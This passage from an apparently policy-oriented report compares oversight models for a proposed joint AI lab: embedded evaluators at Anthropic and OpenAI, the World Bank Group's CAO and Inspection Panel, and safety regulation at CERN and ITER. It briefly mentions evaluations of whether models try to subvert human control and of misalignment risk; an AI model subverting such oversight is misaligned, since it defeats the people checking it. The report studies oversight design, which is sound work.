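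The NRC applies its limit at every American plant, so there are none without it to compare, and the case for rotation rests mostly on common sense. Rotation would also be harder in a joint lab. The NRC can move inspectors among more than 50 sites, while the safety authority would oversee a single lab and would have to exchange testers with national AI institutes or universities. But knowledge of a particular AI model goes out of date much faster than knowledge of a reactor, so the authority would lose less when a tester left after three years.

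### Embedded evaluators at AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, citing bank supervision as a precedent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

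OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
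|---|---|---|
| Access | Six evaluators with employee-like access | A handful of models, selected evaluations and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Delay | METR published an assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI receives the report before its release |
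| Payment | No fee; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | No fee; OpenAI supplies equipment, workspace and computing |
| Ending the arrangement | Access rests on Anthropic's own commitment | Six-week term; a broader follow-up, intended for early 2027, has no final terms |

The other assessors at OpenAI work under different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control. OpenAI has approved certain employees to talk to the team. If anyone else approaches, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reported. Von Arx complained that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects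 to deepen its relationships with assessors.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms, under which METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer shows some independence, but a possible purchase price is a much larger inducement than a job, and other assessors might be more tempted.

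OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are all reasonable concerns. But under American aviation law, the overseer now approves the company's staff, so the FAA approves the people Boeing puts forward. A joint lab could let management run security checks and leave the choice of testers to the safety authority.

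### Who pays, and who knows whom?

Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR partly meets this standard. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. METR still needs Anthropic's permission, computers and offices to do this job.

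Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is further from the standard. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture while acknowledging that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in its clients trusting the models. A field experiment in India tested how much it matters who pays pollution auditors.

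An evaluator can have social as well as financial ties to the company it checks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that it depends on access the company can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that auditing rules would generally disqualify an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

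That is a fair objection to calling METR independent in the way an auditor is, but it is less clear who could replace METR. Few people can assess frontier models, and many of them have studied, worked or lived with the people who build them. A joint lab could require testers to declare such ties and keep them off cases involving close friends. If it banned all such ties, it might be left with testers who could not follow the engineers' explanations.

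### What the first reports contain

METR's publications from October and November give an early look at how its terms work. For its 20 October review, METR had only Anthropic's internal risk report and worked under older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic used neither the veto nor its right to redact. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented but kept its conclusions.

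METR had much deeper access for the next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help rival developers. METR could disclose the redactions and list in general terms what was missing.

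Closer access can therefore leave the public with less to check, because the most useful evidence is also the most sensitive. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which makes its ties to Anthropic matter more. The problem would be smaller inside a joint lab if representatives of the member states could read the full version. OpenAI's pilot has a similar arrangement. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring it any disputes that OpenAI's managers do not resolve.

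METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This disagreement is better evidence of independence than any promise in a contract, although it was about a warning sign and not the company's overall conclusion.

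Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes it, lets OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An employee's warning about a manager would therefore become public only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof.

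Delaying a report could matter as much as redacting it. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but less so when it finds that a model should not go on sale. If an assessor finished such a report two weeks before a release and the company had 30 days to respond, customers would get the model before the warning. A joint lab could avoid this by delaying the release for as long as it delayed the report.

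### Too early to judge

METR's team had been inside Anthropic for less than two months by early December 2026, and Transluce was due to start at OpenAI that month. One New York Fed manager noticed capture within three weeks, but the NRC's rule is based on the assumption that an inspector can stay useful for seven years. Nobody yet knows where in that range embedded evaluators fall, or whether a company would keep an evaluator whose report had led it to lose a major contract. It will take even longer to learn how often evaluators go to work for the companies they assessed. If several did so within a year or two, their earlier reports would seem less independent.

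Transluce may soon provide some useful evidence, as it has promised to report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. If other evaluators did the same for several years, outsiders could see whether refusals became more common after a critical report. They could also see whether evaluators stopped asking, which would be worrying even if the company never refused a request.

Working closely with management may also look easier under the present arrangements than it would be in a joint lab. These evaluators assess and report, while the companies still decide what to train and release. Going by Aghion and Tirole's model, engineers might treat a safety authority with a veto more coldly than Anthropic has treated METR, and the authority would need a firm legal right to the records that METR now sees by invitation. The director could also be denied the power to remove the authority,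 as the World Bank Group tried to ensure when it had its ombudsman report to its board instead of its president.

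## What happened when the World Bank Group moved a watchdog from management to the board?

People who believe a World Bank Group project has harmed them can complain to one of two watchdogs. The Inspection Panel investigates the Bank's loans to governments and has answered to the Bank's board since 1993. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) investigates the Group's work with private companies, which is investment by the International Finance Corporation (IFC) and political-risk insurance from the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA). The CAO answered to the Group's president from 1999 until July 2021, when it began answering to the IFC and MIGA boards.

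The boards are made up of directors who represent the member states, much like a joint lab's governing council. The president and IFC's executives correspond to the lab's management. The CAO stayed in the same organisation and kept the same basic job, so its move is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of changing whom a watchdog reports to.

Neither of these watchdogs can stop a project, which is an important difference from a joint lab's safety authority. They check whether the Group's staff followed its environmental and social policies, often after the damage has occurred. The Group's president also chairs its boards, so the move did not make the CAO fully independent of management.

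| Step | CAO under the president, 1999–2021 | CAO under the boards, since July 2021 | Inspection Panel, since 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the leadership | President, from an independent committee's list | Boards | Board |
| Setting the budget | President | Boards | Board |
| Opening an investigation | CAO alone | CAO, but the board can overturn its decision | Board must approve each one |
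| Responding to an adverse finding | IFC or MIGA replies; president can order action | Management proposes an action plan for the board's approval | Management proposes an action plan for the board's approval |

### The CAO under the president

Formally, the CAO was already fairly independent of management before 2021. The president had to choose its head from a list that excluded anyone who had ever worked for the Group, according to the IFC/MIGA External Review Team's *External Review of IFC/MIGA E&S Accountability, including CAO's Role and Effectiveness* (2020), which the two boards commissioned from outside experts. The CAO decided which complaints to accept, and the president could not edit its reports.

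Once the CAO finished a report, IFC often disagreed with the findings, and when it did, it took no action to correct the faults. The president could side with IFC or order it to act, but presidents tended to let the disputes drag on. IFC's executives lobbied them heavily about the benefits of each investment. A president might well hesitate to overrule the executives for the sake of a few people when a project seemed good for a whole country.

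Management also had some influence over the CAO's budget. Presidents often delegated oversight of the CAO to their managing directors, and IFC's chief executive sometimes gave an opinion on the CAO's budget request. The CAO's budget usually rose by about the same percentage as IFC's, regardless of what the CAO needed.

The reviewers recommended moving the CAO to the boards, partly to remove these conflicts of interest, but they did not think the president's own conflict had contributed much to the inaction. They were more concerned that nobody with enough authority was making IFC respond. Under the president, the CAO had been free to reach unwelcome conclusions, which IFC could then ignore.

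IFC's managers had proposed moving the CAO's investigations to the board and leaving its mediation work with the president. The reviewers rejected the split because complainants might then see the mediators as working for management. The managers' proposal is a little surprising, since it would have sent criticism of them to the board. They may have accepted that the president's role was untenable, or expected the directors to be sympathetic.

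The IFC/MIGA External Review Team saw "no significant disadvantages" in the move. It reasoned that every member state had an interest in helping private companies behave responsibly, so the subject should not divide the board. The founders of a joint lab could make the same argument about safety, since no state wants a catastrophe. But directors who agree on a general aim can still be reluctant to hear that a programme they approved has broken the rules.

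### What improved after 2021?

The boards changed several rules on the day they took over. The new policy required management to answer adverse findings with action plans and to consult the complainants about those plans (IFC, 2021). It also clarified which complaints the CAO could accept about companies that IFC financed indirectly, and gave IFC more chances to settle a complaint early. Any improvement could therefore be due to these rules as much as to the new reporting line.

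The CAO became faster. Overdue cases fell from 58% of its caseload in the 2021 fiscal year to 11% in 2024, according to CAO (2024). A year later, CAO (2025) reported no overdue cases, with 63 cases handled and a record 18 closed. The pandemic had caused part of the backlog, so some of it would probably have cleared even if the CAO had still reported to the president.

Management's responses are better evidence about independence. The CAO reported that IFC's action plans in fiscal year 2025 adopted 88% of the CAO's recommendations. This is a large change from the years when IFC did nothing about findings it disliked, although no equivalent percentage exists for that period. The figure covers only what IFC promised to do. A watchdog can also achieve a high rate by recommending only what management is likely to accept.

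In March 2026, two experts engaged by the boards gave a mostly favourable account of the CAO in the draft of *Task Force on Integration of the World Bank Group Independent Accountability Mechanisms* (2026). They found general respect for its investigations, though IFC's managers and lawyers still disagreed with some of its findings and recommendations. The experts considered such disagreement normal between a watchdog and the people it watches.

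The boards may be raising budgets by a general adjustment, as the president did, instead of estimating what each body needs. The budget figures in the draft suggest this, because the CAO, the Inspection Panel and the Bank's mediation service would each receive between 2.6% and 2.7% more in the 2027 fiscal year than in 2026. If the increase is automatic, the boards are at least not using it to punish a body for a particular finding.

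Lawsuits complicate the comparison further. Farmers and fishermen in India had sued IFC in the US over a power plant it helped finance, relying partly on the CAO's findings. In 2019 the US Supreme Court ruled that IFC did not have the near-total immunity it had claimed. A lower court ruled for IFC the next year on other grounds, but the case gave IFC a new reason to deal with complaints before they reached a judge, and more to lose from an adverse CAO finding. The 2020 reviewers advised the CAO to word its findings with restraint because litigants might use them. A joint lab that could be sued over an accident would have a similar reason to want cautious language from its safety authority.

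### Bridge International Academies

IFC invested $13.5 million in Bridge International Academies, a company that ran low-cost private schools in Kenya and other countries. CAO staff visited Kenya in February 2020 to look into complaints about the schools, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *World Bank's IFC refuses compensation to victims of harm in African schools*. That September the CAO opened a case on its own initiative to examine whether IFC had made sure that Bridge could prevent and respond to child sexual abuse.

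In 2023 The Intercept, an American news site, alleged that IFC's management had interfered with the investigation. The law firm Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer then looked into the matter. It found no "intent to obstruct or frustrate" the CAO, but concluded that IFC could have cooperated in a more "timely, efficient, and rigorous manner", according to *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026) by the ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists.

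Slow cooperation can hurt an investigation even if no one intends it to. Witnesses move away, and an investor may sell its stake and lose its influence over the company, as IFC did with Bridge in 2022. Even after the CAO began answering to the boards, it still needed documents and answers from IFC's staff. The case had begun ten months before the move, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to each arrangement.

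The boards' involvement produced action plans but did not settle who should pay compensation. A second CAO investigation found failures in school safety and working conditions at Bridge. The CAO asked IFC to work with the company on compensating the people affected, according to a leaked summary that The Intercept (2024) described. The Eastleigh Voice reported that IFC refused to compensate victims itself. The CAO is now monitoring how IFC carries out its plan in the sexual abuse case.

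### The board overrules the CAO

In early 2022, Cambodian borrowers complained of predatory lending and aggressive debt collection by six microfinance lenders that IFC had financed. The CAO decided on 13 June 2023 that the complaint deserved an investigation. IFC's management objected that the subject was outside the CAO's mandate, and the board gave itself until 28 July to uphold or overturn the CAO's decision, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023). Management later withdrew its objection, so the investigation went ahead.

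Under the old rules, the president could not interfere with the CAO's choice of cases. Moving the CAO to the board therefore gave management a new place to appeal. Management lost nothing by appealing, and the investigators had to wait while the board considered whether they could start.

The CAO sent its 142-page report to the board in October 2025. It concluded that IFC had failed to follow its own sustainability policy and that borrowers had suffered as a result. The ICIJ saw an earlier draft that described the problems in far more detail. The CAO may have cut the detail for ordinary reasons, such as length or weak evidence, or to make the report easier for the board to accept.

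IFC's management replied that the policy did not cover microfinance. On 23 June 2026 the board agreed, declaring that there had been "no policy noncompliance" (IFC, 2026). It still approved a special plan for the 18 complainants, under which IFC would hire someone to help them seek easier repayment terms. Two days later, Janine Ferretti, the head of the CAO, announced her resignation. She linked her resignation to the board's decision in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (Ferretti, 2026).

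The board then ordered the CAO to suspend its other cases about the treatment of microfinance borrowers and to accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) listed ten affected cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda.

The board had a reasonable claim to decide what the policy covered, since it had approved the policy. It also overruled the CAO openly. The CAO's report and management's reply came out together, so anyone can compare them. But the decision would have looked much more like legitimate direction if the directors had ruled that microfinance was outside the policy in July 2023, before anyone knew what the investigators would find.

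The directors ruled in IFC's favour after reading an adverse finding, and before they had settled the standard for future cases. The board's list of decisions shows that they left the question of whether the policy should cover the protection of borrowers to the policy's next update. They also had a stake in the answer, because IFC had put over $400 million into Cambodian microfinance and microlending was a priority for the Bank's leadership.

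The outcome for the borrowers was less one-sided. Before 2021, the CAO's findings stood, but IFC could leave the harm uncorrected. In this case, the board rejected the finding but still ordered some help. Critics argue that the plan falls well short of what the CAO recommended, but the 18 complainants may still receive more than some earlier ones whose complaints the CAO upheld. The borrowers in the suspended cases are worse off because the CAO cannot open their cases and so cannot make any findings.

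Nobody outside the board knows which member states supported the decision. Inclusive Development International's *World Bank Board Denies Recourse to Millions of Victims of Predatory Lending* called for each director's vote to be made public. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the directors were protecting a government, defending investments they had approved or agreeing with IFC's lawyers. The secrecy also let the directors avoid explaining their votes at home, as it did the national supervisors in the Danske case.

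The CAO's head had no bonus at stake and no director-general above her, yet management still got the result it wanted. Management no longer controlled the CAO, but it could persuade the board, which did. In the earlier example with invented numbers, moving the safety authority under the council cuts management's direct offer from 30 to 10, but the calculation doesn't account for management trying to influence the council instead, as it might.

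Some evidence also suggests that the board held back findings. The ICIJ reported in 2025 that the directors had kept a damaging CAO report about a rubber company in Liberia from the public for over a year.

Fairly simple rules could protect a joint lab from both problems. The council could settle disputes about the safety authority's remit before an investigation starts and lose the right to reopen them until the investigation ends. The authority could publish its findings on a fixed date, with only sensitive details removed, whether or not the council has agreed on a response.

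### A panel that needs permission to investigate

The Inspection Panel is a watchdog that has answered to member states from the beginning. Its three panelists each serve a single five-year term and cannot work for the Group afterwards. These rules protect them better than anything the CAO's head had, since the 2020 reviewers wanted that post to be renewable after annual board evaluations.

But the Panel cannot start an investigation without the board's consent. According to the Inspection Panel's *Mandate and Procedures*, the Panel decides whether a complaint is eligible and recommends what to do, and the directors approve or reject its recommendation. In the 1990s they often refused investigations. The board turned down one into a development project in the Brazilian Amazon in January 1996, and another into the resettlement of people displaced by Brazil's Itaparica dam in September 1997.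 That same month, it limited an inquiry into power stations at Singrauli, India, to work at the Bank's headquarters in Washington.

Borrowing governments had reason to resist investigations. The Panel formally investigated the Bank, but any account of what had gone wrong was likely to embarrass the government that ran the project, and other borrowers knew they might be next. The Bank's managers also helped to prevent investigations by preparing remedial plans with the borrower before the board met, which made an inquiry seem unnecessary. The approval rule made it easy for managers and borrowers to avoid a report that neither wanted.

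A refusal of this kind does more damage than an override because it leaves the public without a full investigation to read, as happened with Itaparica. When the board rejected the CAO's finding on Cambodia, the public could still read 142 pages of evidence.

In April 1999 the directors agreed to authorise an investigation if a complaint met a short list of technical conditions, without debating the complaint's merits. They also told management to send its response to the Panel and not to lobby the board about a complaint in the meantime. Since then the board has approved nearly every investigation the Panel has recommended.

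The 1999 rules are probably the best evidence in the World Bank's history against the strong sceptical claim that protection from one side always weakens protection from the other. They made it harder for borrowing states to block an investigation and for managers to talk the board out of one. No one else gained the influence these two groups lost. The directors kept their vote but gave up most of the grounds for voting no.

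The high approval rate may make the board look more willing to allow investigations than it is, because a panel that needs permission has a reason not to ask for investigations it might be refused. The Panel also receives few complaints for the amount the Bank lends. It had ten open cases in the 2026 fiscal year, compared with the CAO's 46, and the World Bank Group Task Force found the Panel's conditions for accepting a complaint more restrictive than those of similar bodies. The Panel cannot recommend remedies, and it can check whether management keeps its promises only in some cases.

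In 2017 the board asked one of its committees to review the Panel's powers, and the directors representing the member states then argued for more than two years about strengthening the Panel. According to *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* (Edwards, 2020), many European and US directors wanted stronger accountability, while some borrowers, such as India, resisted. India had already been through Panel investigations. The US and the richer European states do not borrow from the Bank, so they would have much less to lose from a stronger Panel.

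Under the compromise of March 2020, communities could complain up to 15 months after a loan closed, but only about new projects. Previously, they had to complain before the loan closed. The Panel could verify whether management had carried out its action plans, but only in complex or risky cases and with the board's approval. The board would appoint a new official to run a mediation service and take over some of the Panel's administration.

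David Hunter, a law professor at American University, worried about this last change. He told Edwards that the new official's role in the Panel's budget and staff reporting lines could hinder its work. The Panel's members would keep their protected terms, but someone else might control their staff. A joint lab could make the same mistake by giving the head of its safety authority a secure post but leaving the testers under another official.

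A joint lab might also divide its members the way the Bank's lending does. States that host the data centres would have more to fear from inspections than states that only contribute money. If the hosts could block new powers for the safety authority, it might have to work for years with the powers it started with. The founders would do better to give it the power to open investigations in the treaty itself, before anyone knows whose data centre will need investigating.

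### Merging the watchdogs

On 8 June 2026, two weeks before they rejected the CAO's finding on Cambodia, the Group's boards voted to merge the CAO, the Panel and the Bank's mediation service into one body. A director-general will lead it and report to the boards. The 2020 reviewers had considered merging the CAO and the Panel but advised against it for the time being, because their rules and working cultures were so different.

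The boards had asked a two-person task force to study the question again. The World Bank's *Task Force Mandate* (2026) names the members as Charles Di Leva and David Fairman. Fairman had also served on the 2020 review, according to CBI, the mediation organisation where he was managing director. In their March draft, the two men found no crisis in any of the three bodies and concluded that a merger might not be urgent.

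They did see some good reasons for one. The Group had already combined the staff who manage environmental and social risks in public and private projects, so the same team could face two watchdogs with different rules, depending on where a project's money came from. Complainants, many of whom have limited literacy or no computer, struggle to find out that the watchdogs exist, let alone which one to approach.

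The Bank made a similar case in public. World Bank (2026) argued that one body would be simpler for complainants and would reduce fragmentation across the Group. It promised "non-regression", meaning that the new policy should not weaken existing protections. It also said that the three bodies would keep working under their current rules in the meantime, and that no active or pending cases would be affected. Four weeks later the CAO announced the suspension of its microfinance cases, which the board had ordered because of the dispute over Cambodia, not because of the merger.

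In its *Statement on the Draft Report on Integration* (2026), the CAO said it would have preferred to align the watchdogs' policies before changing their structure. It warned that doing both at once could delay cases and weaken protections. It particularly disliked an option with two equal heads for investigation and mediation, because staff who served both would have no clear superior and disputes would go to the boards. The boards chose a single head, which avoids that problem but makes the choice of that person matter much more.

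Critics objected to the process as well as the result. Dustin Schäfer of the German campaign group Urgewald complained in the Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) that the boards had published the task force's final report only after voting, so outsiders could not check what had changed since the draft. He also objected that the boards had voted for a new structure before anyone had written its rules. Stephanie Amoako of the advocacy group Accountability Counsel said in its *World Bank weighs consolidating its three accountability mechanisms* that the existing bodies were generally working well.

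In September, Amoako and Megan Pearson described the merger as part of a longer series of decisions in TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, "Efficiency" is Code for "Weak Accountability"* (2026). They wrote that the board had approved a hydroelectric project in Bhutan earlier in the year without letting local people complain to the CAO, although IFC was helping to finance it. They added that the Bank had agreed with other lenders that some shared projects would follow only one lender's standards, and that people could then complain only to that lender's watchdog. These are critics' accounts of decisions the Bank defends as more efficient, but they show that a board can narrow a watchdog's work by reducing the number of projects it covers, without changing its budget or staff.

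Danny Bradlow, a professor at the University of Pretoria, set a stricter test for the new body. He told Schäfer that its investigators could be independent only if the board appointed them, they reported only to the board, and management had no say in their work. These conditions would address the problems the 2020 review found, but they would not have helped the CAO in June 2026, when it reported to the board and the board overruled it.

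Much will depend on whether the new body adopts the Panel's rules or the CAO's. If the boards apply the Panel's approval rule to private projects, they will be able to stop investigations that the CAO could previously open by itself. According to the CAO, the task force's draft proposed that the watchdog keep the authority to open investigations. CAO's *External Reviews & Effectiveness Assessments* describes a separate, ongoing review of the CAO's 2021 policy. That review covers the rules for complaints about banks and other lenders that IFC finances, so it could affect whether cases like the Cambodian one reach the watchdog.

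The boards began recruiting the director-general in June. More than 50 civil society groups asked them to include outside representatives in the selection, as the CAO's policy had long required and the task force had recommended. In July the boards chose Ibrahim Pam, a Nigerian lawyer who chairs the Inspection Panel, to run the CAO as well from 2 August until the new head arrives, according to *Nigeria's Ibrahim Pam Named Acting Head Of World Bank Accountability Office* (Dabang, 2026). This put one person in charge of both watchdogs before the boards had settled the rules for the body that will replace them.

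## How do existing international laboratories oversee their own safety?

The World Bank Group's watchdogs are part of the organisation they oversee, so its president or its boards could usually make the final decision. Two international laboratories, CERN and ITER, also deal with regulators that answer to neither the lab's council nor its management. CERN mostly judges its own safety, in cooperation with the French and Swiss radiation authorities. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building in southern France. It needs a French regulator's approval before some of its least reversible steps, and in 2022 the regulator withheld that approval.

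### Immunity at CERN

Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. The council appoints the director-general, normally for five years, and can dismiss them only if two-thirds of all member states agree. CERN's health and safety unit reports to the director-general, so its staff may have to contradict the person who oversees them.

CERN's legal immunities are meant to let it work independently and to stop any single member state from influencing it directly, as Forkel-Wirth (2016) explained in a talk on CERN's radiation protection. But CERN's international status also exempts it from the rules for French nuclear installations and from the French nuclear regulator's direct authority, according to IRSN (2024), the regulator's technical adviser at the time. This fits the weak form of the sceptical claim, since a rule against interference by states also removed an outside check on the lab's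 managers.

France and Switzerland have recovered part of that check by negotiation. CERN's accelerators cross the border between them, and each country used to have its own agreement with the lab, so different rules applied to the two halves of what a CERN paper called a single entity from a technical viewpoint. In November 2010, CERN and the two countries signed one agreement on radiation protection and the safety of CERN's facilities. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), published by ASN, France's nuclear regulator until 2025, described it as a formal framework for the host countries' monitoring.

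According to CERN, French and Swiss authorities keep their own radiation monitors on the site, so they do not have to rely on CERN's readings. But their agreement with CERN is a framework for collaboration, and it gives them a weaker position than a regulator that licensed the lab would have.

### Could the collider destroy the Earth?

In 2008 CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides particles at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Some people feared it would create a microscopic black hole that could swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a particle that might convert ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Radiation limits could not be used to judge these risks.

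CERN's management asked a group of physicists to update an earlier safety review, according to *The LHC is safe* (Ellis and Alvarez-Gaumé, 2008). The group's report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), confirmed that the collisions presented no danger. Four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division, and the fifth at a research institute in Moscow.

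Their main evidence came from cosmic rays, particles from space that can hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC produces. Over the planet's lifetime, cosmic rays have caused about 100,000 times as many of these collisions as the LHC's experiments would, and the Earth still exists.

Black holes needed a further argument, because one made by a cosmic-ray collision would probably fly straight through the Earth, while a slower one made by the collider might stay inside. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs, dead stars dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. If the LHC could make black holes that grew quickly enough to threaten the Earth, cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. Mangano was also one of the five physicists who wrote the safety review, which relied on this work.

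The president of CERN's council asked the Scientific Policy Committee, a group of scientists who advise the council, for an independent opinion. Five of its members examined the review and the black-hole paper. In the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, they fully endorsed the conclusion that there was no basis for concern. CERN announced that the full committee agreed unanimously. The council did not delay the project, and CERN sent the first beam around the ring on 10 September 2008.

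The council therefore had advice from people who did not work for the director-general. But all five panel members were physicists, none came from a safety regulator, and at least two, Peter Braun-Munzinger and Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, were working on LHC experiments.

### Bias and error

The legal scholar Eric Johnson criticised this kind of review in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). The physicists who knew most about the risk had careers that depended on the collider, and their friends and colleagues had spent years building it. Johnson also noted that the case for safety kept changing. Physicists first argued that colliders could not make black holes, then that any black holes would evaporate immediately, and then that the survival of dense stars ruled out a disaster. The experts were confident even before they had the later arguments, which may well have been better.

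Johnson also objected that CERN's immunity left worried outsiders with no court that could hear them. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the collider, as Physics World reported, but a judge dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction. Johnson thought judges could handle such a case without settling the physics, by examining the reviewers' conflicts of interest, how stable the underlying theory was, and how hard anyone had looked for mistakes.

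Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg raised a problem that would remain even if the reviewers had nothing to gain. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), they argued that when experts calculate a tiny risk, the chance that their argument contains a mistake may be much larger than the risk itself. The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(disaster | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

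Suppose a safety review puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that the review has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000. With these invented figures, the possibility of a flawed review adds a 1 in 10 million chance of disaster, which is 100 times the review's own estimate. For a disaster that would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 8 to about 800. More precise calculations within the review would hardly change that total, but a second team looking for mistakes might.

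Nine days after the LHC's first beam, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of its magnets and released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. CERN's engineers had misjudged the worst case and designed the pressure-relief system for a much smaller leak. The accident had nothing to do with black holes and threatened nobody outside the site, but it delayed the collider by more than a year.

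The physicists have a good reply to much of this criticism, which is that a mistake in a safety proof does not by itself make a machine dangerous. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee explained that a black hole could threaten the Earth only if several unlikely things were all true. Space would need extra dimensions with very peculiar properties, and black holes would have to fail to evaporate yet still lose their electric charge, through a process that depends on very similar physics. The example's figure of 1 in 10,000 may therefore be far too high for the LHC.

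Giddings and Mangano also assumed the worst wherever the evidence was uncertain, and made a second argument from neutron stars. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, for unrelated reasons, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. The second argument added less assurance than this example suggests, because both arguments depended on facts about cosmic rays, and the committee acknowledged that the neutron-star argument still needed some confirmation.

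The physicists probably had the better case on the LHC, partly because outsiders could check it. The evidence about cosmic rays and stars was public, and an astronomer with no interest in the collider could have become famous by finding a fatal mistake in the argument. A joint AI lab that kept its test results secret would lose this outside check. Its council would have to rely much more on the reviewers' honesty, so Johnson's objection to insiders would be stronger there than at CERN.

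### Why ITER answers to a French regulator

The European Commission's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) requires ITER to obey the host state's laws on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing, and ITER's immunities do not reduce that duty. ITER's headquarters agreement with France, published by the French atomic energy commission (CEA, 2008), makes ITER's buildings and documents inviolable and, in the same article, provides for on-site inspections.

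ITER is a nuclear operator under French law, like the owner of a power plant. It answered to the inspectors at ASN until January 2025, when France merged ASN with IRSN, a body of technical experts, to form a new regulator, ASNR.

| Lever | CERN's safety unit | French regulator at ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Director-general | French president and the heads of both houses of parliament choose the commissioners |
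| Dismissal | Director-general | Commissioners serve a single six-year term and are very hard to remove |
| Budget | Part of CERN's budget | French state |
| Staffing | CERN employees | The regulator's own inspectors and experts |
| Information | Access as colleagues | Legal right to inspect; ITER must submit evidence before key steps |
| Override | Director-general | French courts can review decisions; ITER's council and management cannot |

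ITER also has its own "independent" nuclear safety section, but it belongs to a department that reports to the director-general, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026). The French regulator, ASNR, examined this internal system in August 2025 and found two internal inspectors who carried out about 15 inspections a year. Work on the site was increasing sharply at the time, and about 6,000 people took part in it during 2025. In its *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 7 août 2025* (2025), ASNR asked ITER to show whether its checks were sufficient. An outside regulator can therefore support a lab's internal safety staff, who may find it awkward to tell the director-general that they are understaffed.

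### The hold on the tokamak

ITER's central machine, the tokamak, will heat hydrogen to more than 100 million degrees Celsius inside a ring-shaped steel vessel. Workers will have to weld the vessel together from nine sectors. Welding is hard to undo, so in 2013 ASN made it a "hold point", a step that ITER cannot begin without the regulator's agreement. ITER asked for that agreement on 1 February 2021, and ASN had a year to reply.

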